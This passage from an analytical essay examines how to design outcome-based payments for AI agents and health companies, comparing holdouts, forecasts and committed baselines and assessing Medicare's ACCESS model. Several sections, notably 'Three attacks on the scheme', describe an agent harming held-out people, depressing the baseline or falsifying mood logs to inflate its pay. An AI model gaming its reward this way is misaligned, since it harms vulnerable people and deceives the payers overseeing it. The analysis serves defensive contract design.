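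Even baselines that are right on average can lead to overpayment if companies choose where to take part. Suppose a payer sets baselines for many cities, and the baselines typically miss no-agent welfare by 2 points in either direction. The errors would roughly cancel out if companies had to serve every city, but if they join only where the baseline is too low, the average error will be 1.6 points. In a city of 10,000 people, that adds $160,000 to the bill, even if the agent does nothing.

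Forest developers could do this by choosing remote areas that nobody was likely to clear, and a Medicare experiment shows that hospitals do it too. *Voluntary Regulation* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2021) studied a program that paid hospitals one predetermined amount for a sequence of related services, such as those around a hip or knee replacement, instead of a fee for each one. Medicare planned a five-year randomized trial in which hospitals assigned to the new payment had to participate. The trial covered 171 metropolitan areas, according to J-PAL's *Voluntary Regulation*. After two years, Medicare made participation voluntary for half of those hospitals.

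Hospitals were more likely to stay if they could increase their revenue without changing their behavior, which Einav and colleagues call selection on levels. They also found selection on slopes, where hospitals were more likely to stay if they had changed their behavior a lot while the program was compulsory. Selection on slopes helps the payer because it keeps the hospitals that respond most to the incentive. Overall, though, the voluntary program gave hospitals inefficient transfers and left society worse off than the old payment system. They estimate that other feasible designs could substantially reduce those transfers.

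A welfare payer could require a company to accept a whole group of cities before the company sees their baselines, or choose the cities at random. The payer also has to limit exits, because drift reveals over time which baselines are favorable. In the drift example above, after a year a company would earn nothing in a city where welfare is falling and would want to leave, while a company in a city where welfare is rising would earn double and stay. The contract should therefore run for a fixed term, and a company that leaves early should still have to pay for any negative results through the end of that term.

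## Choosing and combining the defenses

The credited improvement is the sum of true lift (Y1 − Y0*), degradation (Y0* − Y0), and misreporting or error (Y0 − B). No single defense keeps all the unwanted parts out of the payment. The table assumes the running example's lift of 3 points and treats one payment period as a year. Its figures and all those worked out below for the running example are illustrative.

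| Defense | What it protects against | Cost | More people and wider AI use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random holdout | Misreporting and error (Y0 − B) | The lift that held-out people miss: 300 person-points a year for every 100 people | A bigger program can hold out a smaller share, but this raises leverage. Volunteers become scarce as AI spreads | The agent gains by harming held-out people |
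| Agent's own report, tested by withholding | Misreporting (Y0 − B) | The same, plus a fee to cover an honest agent's penalties | The same, and the penalty must rise as the share withheld falls | The agent can make a low report come true |
| Reference forecast | Degradation (Y0* − Y0) | Clean data and an independent modeler | Random misses average out, but bias doesn't. Training data go out of date as free AI improves | Bias and contamination |
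| Committed baseline | Degradation and misreporting after the commitment | Very little to run | Works for any number of people, but expires sooner when AI changes fast | Drift, and manipulation before the commitment |

### The order of decisions

A payer can narrow the choice by answering five questions in order.

1. Are there people without the agent who would accept a random draw? With about 360 of them held out, the payer can measure a 3-point lift directly. With 100, it can do little more than check a forecast. With none, it needs a forecast or a committed baseline, or it can pay only for improvements over an older version of the agent.
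2. Can the agent reach them? If held-out people don't compete with clients and share few contacts with them, an ordinary holdout can set the baseline. Otherwise the payer should hold out whole towns, or take the baseline from a forecast and use the holdout only for checking.
3. Are there data from before the agent? They must also predate the company's knowledge of the contract. If they don't exist, the payer can delay the launch to collect them or use data from towns the agent has never reached.
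4. How fast do conditions change? If welfare drifts by 0.25 points a month, a fixed number is off by a full point after four months. The payer then needs a rule that uses data from other cities, or a baseline that it corrects every year.
5. Is the harm from withholding tolerable? Holding out 100 people forgoes welfare worth $3,000 a year at the payer's rate, which is small next to a bill of almost $300,000. But if most eligible people are in danger, the payer can't run a holdout, however many would volunteer.

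A health-coaching agent with clients spread across a country rarely affects people outside its client list, so an ordinary holdout of several hundred people would be enough. The clients of a job-search agent in a single city compete with the job seekers it doesn't serve, so its payer would do better with a forecast trained on data from before the launch and checked in cities without the agent.

### Which gaps overlap

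A holdout and a tested report both reward the agent for harming people who are denied its help, so using them together adds little protection. A forecast and a committed baseline both depend on old data and become inaccurate when conditions change. Combining a holdout with either a forecast or a committed baseline makes more sense.

Suppose an agent raises its clients' welfare by 3 points and the baseline was committed at 60. If a recession lowers everyone's welfare by 5 points, the baseline credits the agent with −2 points, while a holdout gives the correct 3. A holdout also corrects a biased forecast. If competition from clients instead pushes held-out people down to 56, the holdout credits the agent with 7 points, while the committed baseline gives the correct 3 and so doesn't reward the agent for harming them.

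In both cases, held-out people score below the committed baseline, so the payer needs scores from towns without the agent to tell whether to trust the held-out group's scores or the baseline.

None of the defenses detects damage that reaches everyone before measurement begins. If a company's older app had already made all 10,000 people 3 points worse off, the survey that sets a committed baseline would record 57 instead of 60. The forecaster would work from scores the app had already lowered, and the holdout would consist of people it had already harmed.

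### Correcting this year's payment or next year's

A payer with a forecast and a small holdout can pay on the corrected forecast, which adds held-out people's average forecast error to the clients' average forecast. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) calls this correction the rectifier. The correction removes the forecast's bias but, according to *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, adds noise if forecasts vary as much as real scores and the correlation between the two is below 0.5. Leverage also stays at 99 when 100 of 10,000 people are held out, so the agent still gains by harming the held-out people.

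The payer can instead pay this year on the forecast alone, and use the holdout only to audit the forecast and correct next year's. Harming a held-out person then earns the agent nothing this year. But if the payer carries the whole error into next year's baseline, the agent still gains its 99 points a year late, or 495 if the correction stays in place for five years. The payer should therefore recompute the correction every year from the original forecast, so that one year's errors affect only one later payment.

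The delay still weakens the incentive. The company has to keep the contract for another year to profit, and the payer can investigate during that year. Training the agent only on each year's pay doesn't directly reward it for lowering the next year's baseline, but choosing between versions by their pay over several years could restore the incentive.

The drawback is that errors last longer. If the forecasts are 2 points too low, the payer overpays by $198,000 before it corrects them. A small audit may also miss the error. With clean inputs, individual forecast errors have a standard deviation of about 16 points, so an audit of 100 held-out people can reliably detect only a bias of 4.5 points or more. Pooling four years of holdouts lowers that threshold to 2.2 points.

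A compromise is to correct this year's payment by only part of the measured error. If forecasts are typically off by 2 points and the holdout's own error is 1.6 points, applying 61% of the correction is most accurate. The typical error is then about 1.2 points, compared with 1.6 for the full correction, and leverage falls from 99 to 60.

Medical risk scores offer a precedent for using one period's holdout to correct the next. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues fit each period's score to data from people held out during the previous one. They compare this with never updating the score and with refitting it on patients whose treatment it has already influenced. They prove that with a holdout, total cost grows no faster than N^(2/3), where N is the number of people. At that rate, ten times as many people would raise the total about 4.6 times, whereas a constant bias would raise it ten times. *Model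 updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020), which proposed the idea earlier, notes that a random holdout also works like a clinical trial of the score.

A payer that refits its forecaster on held-out people needs to test the new version on different people. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that prediction errors look too small if the same data both train the model and correct it.

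Waiting for a correction can be hard, as Medicare's recent experience shows. Medicare fixed part of the benchmark's growth in advance, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Accountable Care Prospective Trend (ACPT)*, and spending then grew faster than it had forecast. NAACOS's *Flawed Benchmark Policy Taxes Accountable Care's Most Successful Providers* (2026) claims that the error could cost providers more than $700 million in shared savings for care delivered in 2025. NAACOS is a trade association for accountable care organizations, so it has an interest in a high figure.

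In July 2026, CMS (2026), the agency that runs Medicare, proposed a guardrail for new agreements that would keep the forecast growth rate from being more than 1 percentage point below actual national growth or more than 1.5 points above it. Wakely's *The CY 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Could Reshape MSSP Economics* (2026) gives the example of a forecast 2% below actual growth. The guardrail would halve that gap and, because the forecast has a weight of one-third, raise the benchmark update by about 0.33%.

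A welfare payer could keep its baseline within a point of an estimate based on scores in other cities. This guardrail should not depend on the holdout, or the agent could trigger it by harming people in the holdout. Medicare bases a similar guardrail on national spending, which a single organization can hardly change.

For existing agreements, CMS proposes to apply only the lower limit, which raises benchmarks, and to apply it retroactively. It has delayed the settlement for 2025 until November 2026 to allow this. A welfare payer should avoid both one-sided and retroactive corrections. If the agent expects retroactive corrections based on the holdout, it has the same incentive to harm held-out people as under the corrected forecast. A payer that corrects only the errors that hurt the company will overpay on average.

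The contract must also specify how an audit affects payment. California pays companies for energy savings measured at customers' meters. For programs covering many similar buildings, CPUC's *Rulebook for Programs and Projects Based on Normalized Metered Energy Consumption* (2025) requires the measurement method to be fixed before the program starts. It allows early payments, but the total paid must match the savings measured over the following 12 months.

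In *On their best performance*, Torok, Rudolph and colleagues (2024) discuss three residential programs that began before the rulebook existed. Recalculated savings for 2021 were only 16% to 59% of the original claims, yet the original claims remained official. They attribute the gap to the programs' early start and the novelty of the methods. Even a good audit would not protect anyone if a welfare contract left its first estimate in force like this.

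### Taking the higher of two baselines

A payer can also combine a forecast with a holdout by computing a baseline from each and subtracting the higher one from measured welfare. If competition pushes held-out people's welfare down to 56 while the forecast stays at 60, the payer uses 60 and the agent gains nothing from the harm. If welfare rises to 63 for unrelated reasons, the payer uses the holdout's 63 and the agent isn't paid for the rise.

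PJM, the electricity grid operator, adopted the reverse of this rule because its participants gain from a high baseline. It had found companies claiming reductions from levels above the amount that customers could offer as capacity. From November 2011, it measured reductions toward a customer's capacity commitment from the lower of the customer's average use in five peak hours of the previous year and an estimate of what the customer would otherwise have used. If a customer had averaged 10 MW in those peak hours, would have used 12 MW and cut back to 8 MW, it got capacity credit for 2 MW instead of 4, though it could still earn energy payments for all 4.

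Suppliers protested that they had sold reductions as much as three years ahead under the old rule. FERC's *Order Conditionally Accepting Compliance Filing* (2012) accepted PJM's plan to let them buy their way out of those commitments, but required better protection for unavoidable losses on older contracts. A welfare payer can avoid this dispute by writing the rule into the contract from the start.

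Paying agents for improvement over the higher of the two baselines underpays good agents even when both baselines are right on average, because the higher of two noisy estimates tends to be too high. If the forecast is typically off by 2 points and the holdout-corrected baseline by 1.6, the higher one will be about 1 point too high on average. An agent with a true lift of 3 points would lose a third of its pay, or about $101,000 a year.

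The agent also still has an incentive to harm held-out people. If it can't predict which baseline will be higher, each point that one held-out person loses earns it about 50 points on average, half the usual 99. But its total gain can't exceed the $101,000 that the rule costs it, because the baseline can't fall below the forecast.

The rule reduces a good agent's credit much more in a recession, because the forecast then sets the baseline and can turn that credit negative. A company might leave when its clients need the agent most. The rule therefore suits a payer that worries more about sabotage than about losing good agents, and works best for short contracts in stable conditions.

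### A full scheme

The following scheme pays on a forecast and uses 100 held-out people to correct the next year's baseline.

1. Before announcing the contract, the payer takes everyone's scores from last year's routine survey. It also exempts people in danger from the draw.
2. An outside modeler trains a forecaster on people in cities that the agent has never reached, using only inputs the agent can't influence. The modeler then freezes it and forecasts everyone's welfare. The forecasts average 60 and explain 36% of the variance.
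3. Someone independent draws 100 people to go without the agent, and gives the company only the names of its 9,900 clients.
4. At the end of the year, the payer surveys both groups and pays 9,900 × (average client score − baseline) × $10. It subtracts any negative result from later payments.
5. The payer averages held-out people's forecast errors, counting any error above 20 points as 20. Next year's baseline is the original forecast plus this average.
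6. In later years, the payer holds out 100 newcomers who have never used the agent, so that it doesn't measure dependence.

The 20-point cap limits genuine outliers as well as sabotage. A few outliers can matter a lot in a small group. Torok and colleagues report that in a California program with 392 business sites, including two sites the utility had left out lowered the measured savings by 38%.

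The table shows an agent with a true lift of 3 points during a two-year recession that lowers welfare by 5 points. It leaves out random errors.

| Year | Welfare without the agent | Clients | Baseline | Credit | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 63 | 60 | 3 | $297,000 |
| 2 (recession) | 55 | 58 | 60 | −2 | −$198,000 |
| 3 (recession) | 55 | 58 | 56.1 | 1.9 | $188,000 |
| 4 | 60 | 63 | 56.1 | 6.9 | $683,000 |
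| 5 | 60 | 63 | 60 | 3 | $297,000 |

The baseline always lags by a year. In year 3 the baseline falls by 3.9 points instead of 5, because about a fifth of held-out people reach the cap. Over the five years, the agent gets credit for 12.8 points per client instead of 15. Without the cap, the total credit would be exactly 15, but only because welfare recovered and the company stayed until it did.

With 100 people held out, chance error typically moves the next year's baseline by 1.3 points, which changes the payment by about $129,000.

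### Three attacks on the scheme

Each attack below exploits a different weakness. The middle column shows what the agent would earn from the attack under a contract that lacks the relevant defense and instead uses an ordinary holdout of 100 people, a baseline measured during an announced month, or a forecast based on the agent's own mood logs.

| Attack | Extra pay without the defense | Extra pay under the scheme |
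|---|---|---|
| Lower 10 held-out people's welfare by 40 points each | $396,000 the same year | Nothing the same year, $198,000 the next |
| Lower everyone's welfare by 3 points while the payer measures the baseline, then restore it | $297,000 | Nothing |
| Record clients' moods as 10 points worse than they are | $495,000 | Nothing |

Harming 10 held-out people by 40 points each lowers the holdout's average by 4 points. Under the scheme, each person's loss counts for at most 20 points if they would otherwise have matched their forecast, so next year's baseline falls by 2 points. If the payer also kept the baseline within a point of what scores in other cities imply, the agent would gain no more than $99,000. The 20-point cap does much less against mild harm to everyone in the holdout. Lowering all 100 people's scores by 2 points would earn the agent $198,000 the same year under an ordinary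 holdout, and about $156,000 the next year under the scheme.

The company earns nothing by lowering welfare just before the start, because the payer already has last year's scores. But suppose its older app had made everyone 3 points worse off before those scores were collected, and the damage lasts unless the new agent repairs it. If the forecast falls by 0.6 points for each point that past scores fall, it drops to 58.2 and the company gains $178,000 in the first year. Held-out people score 57, below even the lowered forecast, so the annual correction lowers the next baseline to about 57.3 and the gain rises to roughly $270,000.

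Altering the mood logs earns nothing because the forecaster doesn't use them. The $495,000 figure is based on the same assumption as before, that forecasts fall by half a point for each point of logged mood. The holdout wouldn't reveal this attack, because held-out people's forecasts would still be right.

The agent can therefore still profit from harming the holdout, and the cheapest remedy is to make the holdout larger. With 400 people held out instead of 100, the same attack on 10 of them would earn the agent $48,000 the next year instead of $198,000. The typical chance error in the correction would also halve, to about 0.65 points. The extra 300 people would miss 900 person-points a year, worth $9,000 at the payer's rate.

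## How Medicare's ACCESS model measures up

Medicare's ACCESS model (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions) already pays companies for improving people's health over a baseline, and it has a randomized control group. It began on July 5, 2026, will run for ten years, and covers chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, joint pain and depression. About 160 organizations were taking part by September 2026, according to Hospice News' *CMS Adds New Chronic Condition Options to ACCESS Model* (2026). Health plans covering 165 million Americans have pledged to adopt similar payments, according to Mondaq's *CMS Expands ACCESS Model To Cover More Chronic Conditions*, so any weakness in the design could spread to those plans.

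Participants can deliver care through apps, connected devices and AI tools, under a clinician's oversight. CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* gives AI-guided exercise therapy supervised by a physical therapist as one example. The participants are companies and clinics, not autonomous agents, and their targets cover particular health conditions rather than overall welfare. But a company could train its AI on whatever earns these payments, which would give the AI the same incentives.

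### What earns the payment

Under CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*, which applies until the end of 2027, an organization can earn up to $360 for a patient's first year in the program for high blood pressure and related conditions. Medicare pays 80% of this, or $288. CMS pays half of Medicare's share in monthly installments and withholds the rest until the patient's year ends.

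The organization receives full payment if at least 50% of its patients reach all their targets. If only 40% do, it receives 40/50, or 80%, of the full payment. This cut can't exceed 50%. CMS can also cut payments by up to 25% if more than 10% of patients start similar treatment elsewhere, but it applies only the larger of the two cuts.

In the request for applications, CMS's example of a blood-pressure target was a fall of 10 mm Hg (millimeters of mercury) or a final reading below 130/80. The current rules count only systolic pressure, the higher number in a reading, and require it to fall by 15 mm Hg or end below 130. A patient who starts with a depression score of 10 or more must improve by 5 points. For chronic pain, only improvement counts, because CMS has set no fixed level for patients to reach.

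When between 25% and 50% of patients reach their targets, each additional patient who does so earns the organization $576, twice Medicare's share for one patient. Above 50%, additional successes earn nothing, and a 40 mm Hg fall in blood pressure counts the same as a fall of 15. A welfare payoff based on the sum of everyone's lift would reward both the extra patients and the larger improvements. But CMS plans to publish each organization's results, adjusted for how ill its patients are, which may give successful organizations a reason to keep improving.

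CMS has sensible reasons for this design. Sutton and Shiff (2025), two officials at its innovation center, argue in *Improving ACCESS to Technology-Supported Care with Outcome-Aligned Payments* that paying for individual activities limits innovation and can increase costs. Costs could rise because technology makes many of those activities cheap to repeat. CMS measures improvement from each patient's own starting point so that organizations have less reason to avoid the sickest patients. It allows half of patients to miss their targets because some will lose interest.

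### Rules that reward a worse-looking baseline

According to CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*, participants collect the baseline measures themselves and must submit them within 60 days of enrolling a patient. Some participants may also make the measuring equipment. Pennic (2026), in *Withings Medical Launches AI-Backed Clinical Service for Continuous Chronic Disease Management*, describes an ACCESS service that combines Withings' own health devices with a medical group.

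A higher recorded starting blood pressure makes the improvement target easier to meet. If the organization records 150, the patient must get down to 135, but if it records 160 for the same patient, 145 is enough. The alternative target, a reading below 130, doesn't depend on the baseline, but it is harder to meet for anyone who starts above 145.

The baseline also affects the payment rate. The $360 first-year rate applies if at least one measure starts off target and the organization hasn't treated the patient for these conditions in the past two years. If every measure starts on target, the rate is $180, so a reading of 131 instead of 129 can double the payment. The incentive to record a higher baseline disappears when another clinician refers the patient, because the organization then gets the first-year rate even if every measure starts on target.

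The timing rules give organizations further room to choose:

- A blood-pressure reading can be up to 15 days old when the organization submits it, so it can measure on several days and pick one.
- A cholesterol result can be up to a year old, even for patients with high cholesterol. An organization could submit a result from before the patient started taking a statin and get credit for a fall that had already happened.
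- If the organization misses the 60-day deadline, CMS removes the patient from the program, but the organization can enroll the patient again and take a new baseline.
- The final blood-pressure reading can come at any time from 90 days before the end of the patient's year to 60 days after it. If an early reading meets the target, a later rise doesn't cancel the success.

ACCESS also requires a new blood-pressure baseline each year. A patient whose pressure merely fluctuates could have a low final reading, then a high new baseline a few months later, and count as improved again the following year.

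### Regression to the mean

Blood pressure changes with sleep, stress and the time of day, so someone with an unusually high reading today will probably have a lower one next time, even without treatment (an effect called regression to the mean).

If single readings vary around a person's own average with a standard deviation of 10 mm Hg, the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of √2 × 10, or about 14 mm Hg. Among people whose underlying blood pressure hasn't changed, 24% would have a second reading at least 10 mm Hg lower by chance, and 14% would have one at least 15 mm Hg lower.

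The problem is worse for people who enroll on a high reading. Suppose that people's own averages are spread around 135 with a standard deviation of 15. Lasting differences between people then account for 15²/(15² + 10²), or 69%, of the variance in single readings. Someone with a first reading of 160 is 25 points above the average, and the expected next reading keeps only 69% of that gap:

135 + 0.69 × 25 = 152.

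The patient appears to improve by 8 mm Hg although nothing has changed.

CMS reduces this problem by requiring each submission to be an average of at least three readings. The table shows how often people with unchanged blood pressure would still appear to improve, under the same assumptions.

| How the organization measures | Chance of a 10 mm Hg fall | Chance of a 15 mm Hg fall |
|---|---|---|
| Single readings, all patients | 24% | 14% |
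| Single readings, patients who start at 160 | 43% | 29% |
| Averages of three, all patients | 11% | 3% |
| Averages of three, patients who start at 160 | 20% | 7% |
| Highest of four averages at the start, lowest of four at the end | 62% | 29% |

The averages assume that all the readings vary independently. A stressful morning can raise all three readings taken a few minutes apart, so averaging probably helps less than the table suggests. The last row shows that an organization that chose which averages to submit would report an average fall of 12 mm Hg in patients whose underlying blood pressure hadn't changed.

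Patients with several conditions are less likely to succeed by chance because they must reach every target. But a patient who has only high blood pressure and isn't obese has just one demanding target. The others require only that the patient gain no more than 5% in weight and have blood sugar and cholesterol results on file. If 29% of an organization's patients would reach their targets without help, it needs to help only another 21% of patients reach theirs to earn full payment.

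CMS raised the required fall from 10 mm Hg, in its earlier example, to 15. This makes success by chance less common but also denies credit for smaller real improvements. A better remedy would be to use one set of readings to decide which rate applies and the next set as the baseline. Then the high readings that qualified a patient for the $360 rate would not also make the target easier to reach. CMS could also specify in advance which days' readings count, so organizations couldn't choose among them.

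### The safeguards

Organizations must measure blood pressure with a validated upper-arm cuff that sends time-stamped readings electronically, and nobody may type them in. CMS can demand device logs, audit organizations at random or because their data look suspicious, and take back payments for results they can't substantiate. It also collects readings every quarter for monitoring, but these don't affect payment.

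The cuffs make it hard to invent a reading, but an organization can still take a real one at a convenient moment, just as the Maine paper mills inflated their baselines with accurate meters. An app that schedules reminders to use the cuff could learn to send them on busy mornings at the start of the year and on quiet evenings at the end. The rest period CMS requires before each reading would help, but it wouldn't make readings at those two times equivalent.

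CMS has a separate rule for white-coat hypertension, where blood pressure is high in a clinic but normal elsewhere. An organization may enroll patients who say they have been diagnosed with high blood pressure. Those patients must leave the program if later home readings show they don't have it, they take no blood-pressure medication, and they have no other qualifying condition. An organization that submits those readings can keep up to two months' payments, but one that hides them must return all the payments.

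Medicare would pay $48 for those two months, while hiding the readings could earn the organization the full $288. Leaving aside the cost of treatment and any further penalties, reporting the readings earns more only if the organization expects CMS to catch hidden ones at least 83% of the time. Connected cuffs may make detection that likely, since they leave a record. But the rule doesn't cover people who have high blood pressure that clinic readings exaggerate. CMS accepts readings taken in offices and at home, so an organization could measure such a patient in an office at the start and at home a year later.

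ACCESS handles dropout well. CMS still includes patients who quit, lose contact or are missing final results when it calculates the share who reached their targets. The main exceptions are patients who move away or become ineligible.

### A control group that doesn't set the payment

CMS also randomly withholds ACCESS from some applicants. In the first year, it assigns 90% of them to the program and 10% to a control group. The organization learns a person's assignment when it checks their eligibility in CMS's system. It takes the baseline afterward, so it can't use the baseline to influence the assignment. People in the control group can't join that part of ACCESS for 12 months, but they keep all their usual Medicare benefits.

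Before checking, the organization must tell applicants that the service is part of a test of a new payment model and that CMS may receive their data, subject to privacy protections. It must also tell them that they may be randomly assigned to a comparison group, and that this won't affect their ordinary Medicare coverage. The organization must use standard wording from CMS to tell people they are in the comparison group, which prevents it from discouraging or alarming those it has to turn away.

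The evaluators will use the control group to estimate how ACCESS affects health and Medicare spending. CMS may change the 90:10 split in later years or drop the control group, depending on how many people enroll and how well the evaluation can detect an effect. CMS does not use the control group to calculate payments, which depend on the baseline that the organization submits. The evaluators could therefore find that ACCESS has no effect on blood pressure even though organizations received full payment for patients whose readings fell by chance.

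Keeping the control group out of the payment formula does have one advantage, because organizations then gain nothing if people in that group do badly. This matters because the organizations know who those people are and have been in contact with them.

The control group's care may also change. CMS has proposed ending ordinary Medicare payments for remote monitoring run by outside technology companies, according to KFF Health News' *Many Medicare Patients Could Lose Access to Remote Monitoring Devices*. The proposal followed federal inspectors' reports raising concerns about fraud and other problems. If people in the control group lost useful monitoring, the measured benefit of ACCESS would grow even if its patients did no better than before.

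### Tying the payment to the control group

Paying for the difference between the ACCESS and control groups would remove the reward for a worse-looking baseline. Suppose ACCESS patients start with single blood pressure readings of 160 mm Hg and end the year at 145, while similar people in the control group end it at 152. The ACCESS patients' readings fell by 15 mm Hg, but only 7 of that would be credited to ACCESS. Because assignment is random, CMS could compare the groups' final readings without using the organization's baseline. As in any holdout, it would have to count everyone randomly assigned to ACCESS.

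CMS already withholds ACCESS from one applicant in ten, so comparing patients with a control group would not deny care to anyone else in the first year. But the comparison would need a permanent control group, which is harder to justify once the program has been shown to work. It would also need blood-pressure readings from people who have no ACCESS cuff. CMS could send cuffs to the control group, but some people might take better care of themselves once they started measuring their blood pressure, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

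A single organization's control group would often be too small. Under the assumptions above, an organization with 1,000 applicants would have 100 people in its control group, and CMS could reliably detect only differences of at least 4.7 mm Hg. With 200 applicants, the minimum would rise to 10.6 mm Hg. Payments would then vary a lot by chance, but CMS designed ACCESS to give organizations a predictable income. Each organization would also have a leverage of 9 over its own control group, as with any 10% holdout.

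CMS could largely solve both problems by pooling the control groups. If 160 organizations had 1,000 applicants each, the combined control group would have 16,000 people, and the standard error of the difference in blood pressure would be only 0.13 mm Hg. An organization with 900 patients would have a leverage of 900/16,000, or about 0.06, because the benefit of harming someone in the control group would be spread across all the organizations.

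A pooled baseline would overpay organizations whose patients are healthier than average. CMS could reduce this error by matching patients with similar people in the control group, using Medicare records from before the draw. It could also keep the current payment formula and use the pooled control group only to set the threshold. If 20% of people in the control group reached the targets without ACCESS, CMS could count only an organization's successes above 20%. To measure that share, CMS would need to take the starting and final readings itself, in the same way for both groups.

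ACCESS has no results yet. Under its rules, organizations can first report final depression and pain scores in January 2027 and final blood-pressure readings in April. In spring 2027, CMS will expand the program to cover heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, substance use disorders and tobacco cessation, and will extend the payment period for bone and joint conditions that cause chronic pain (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*).
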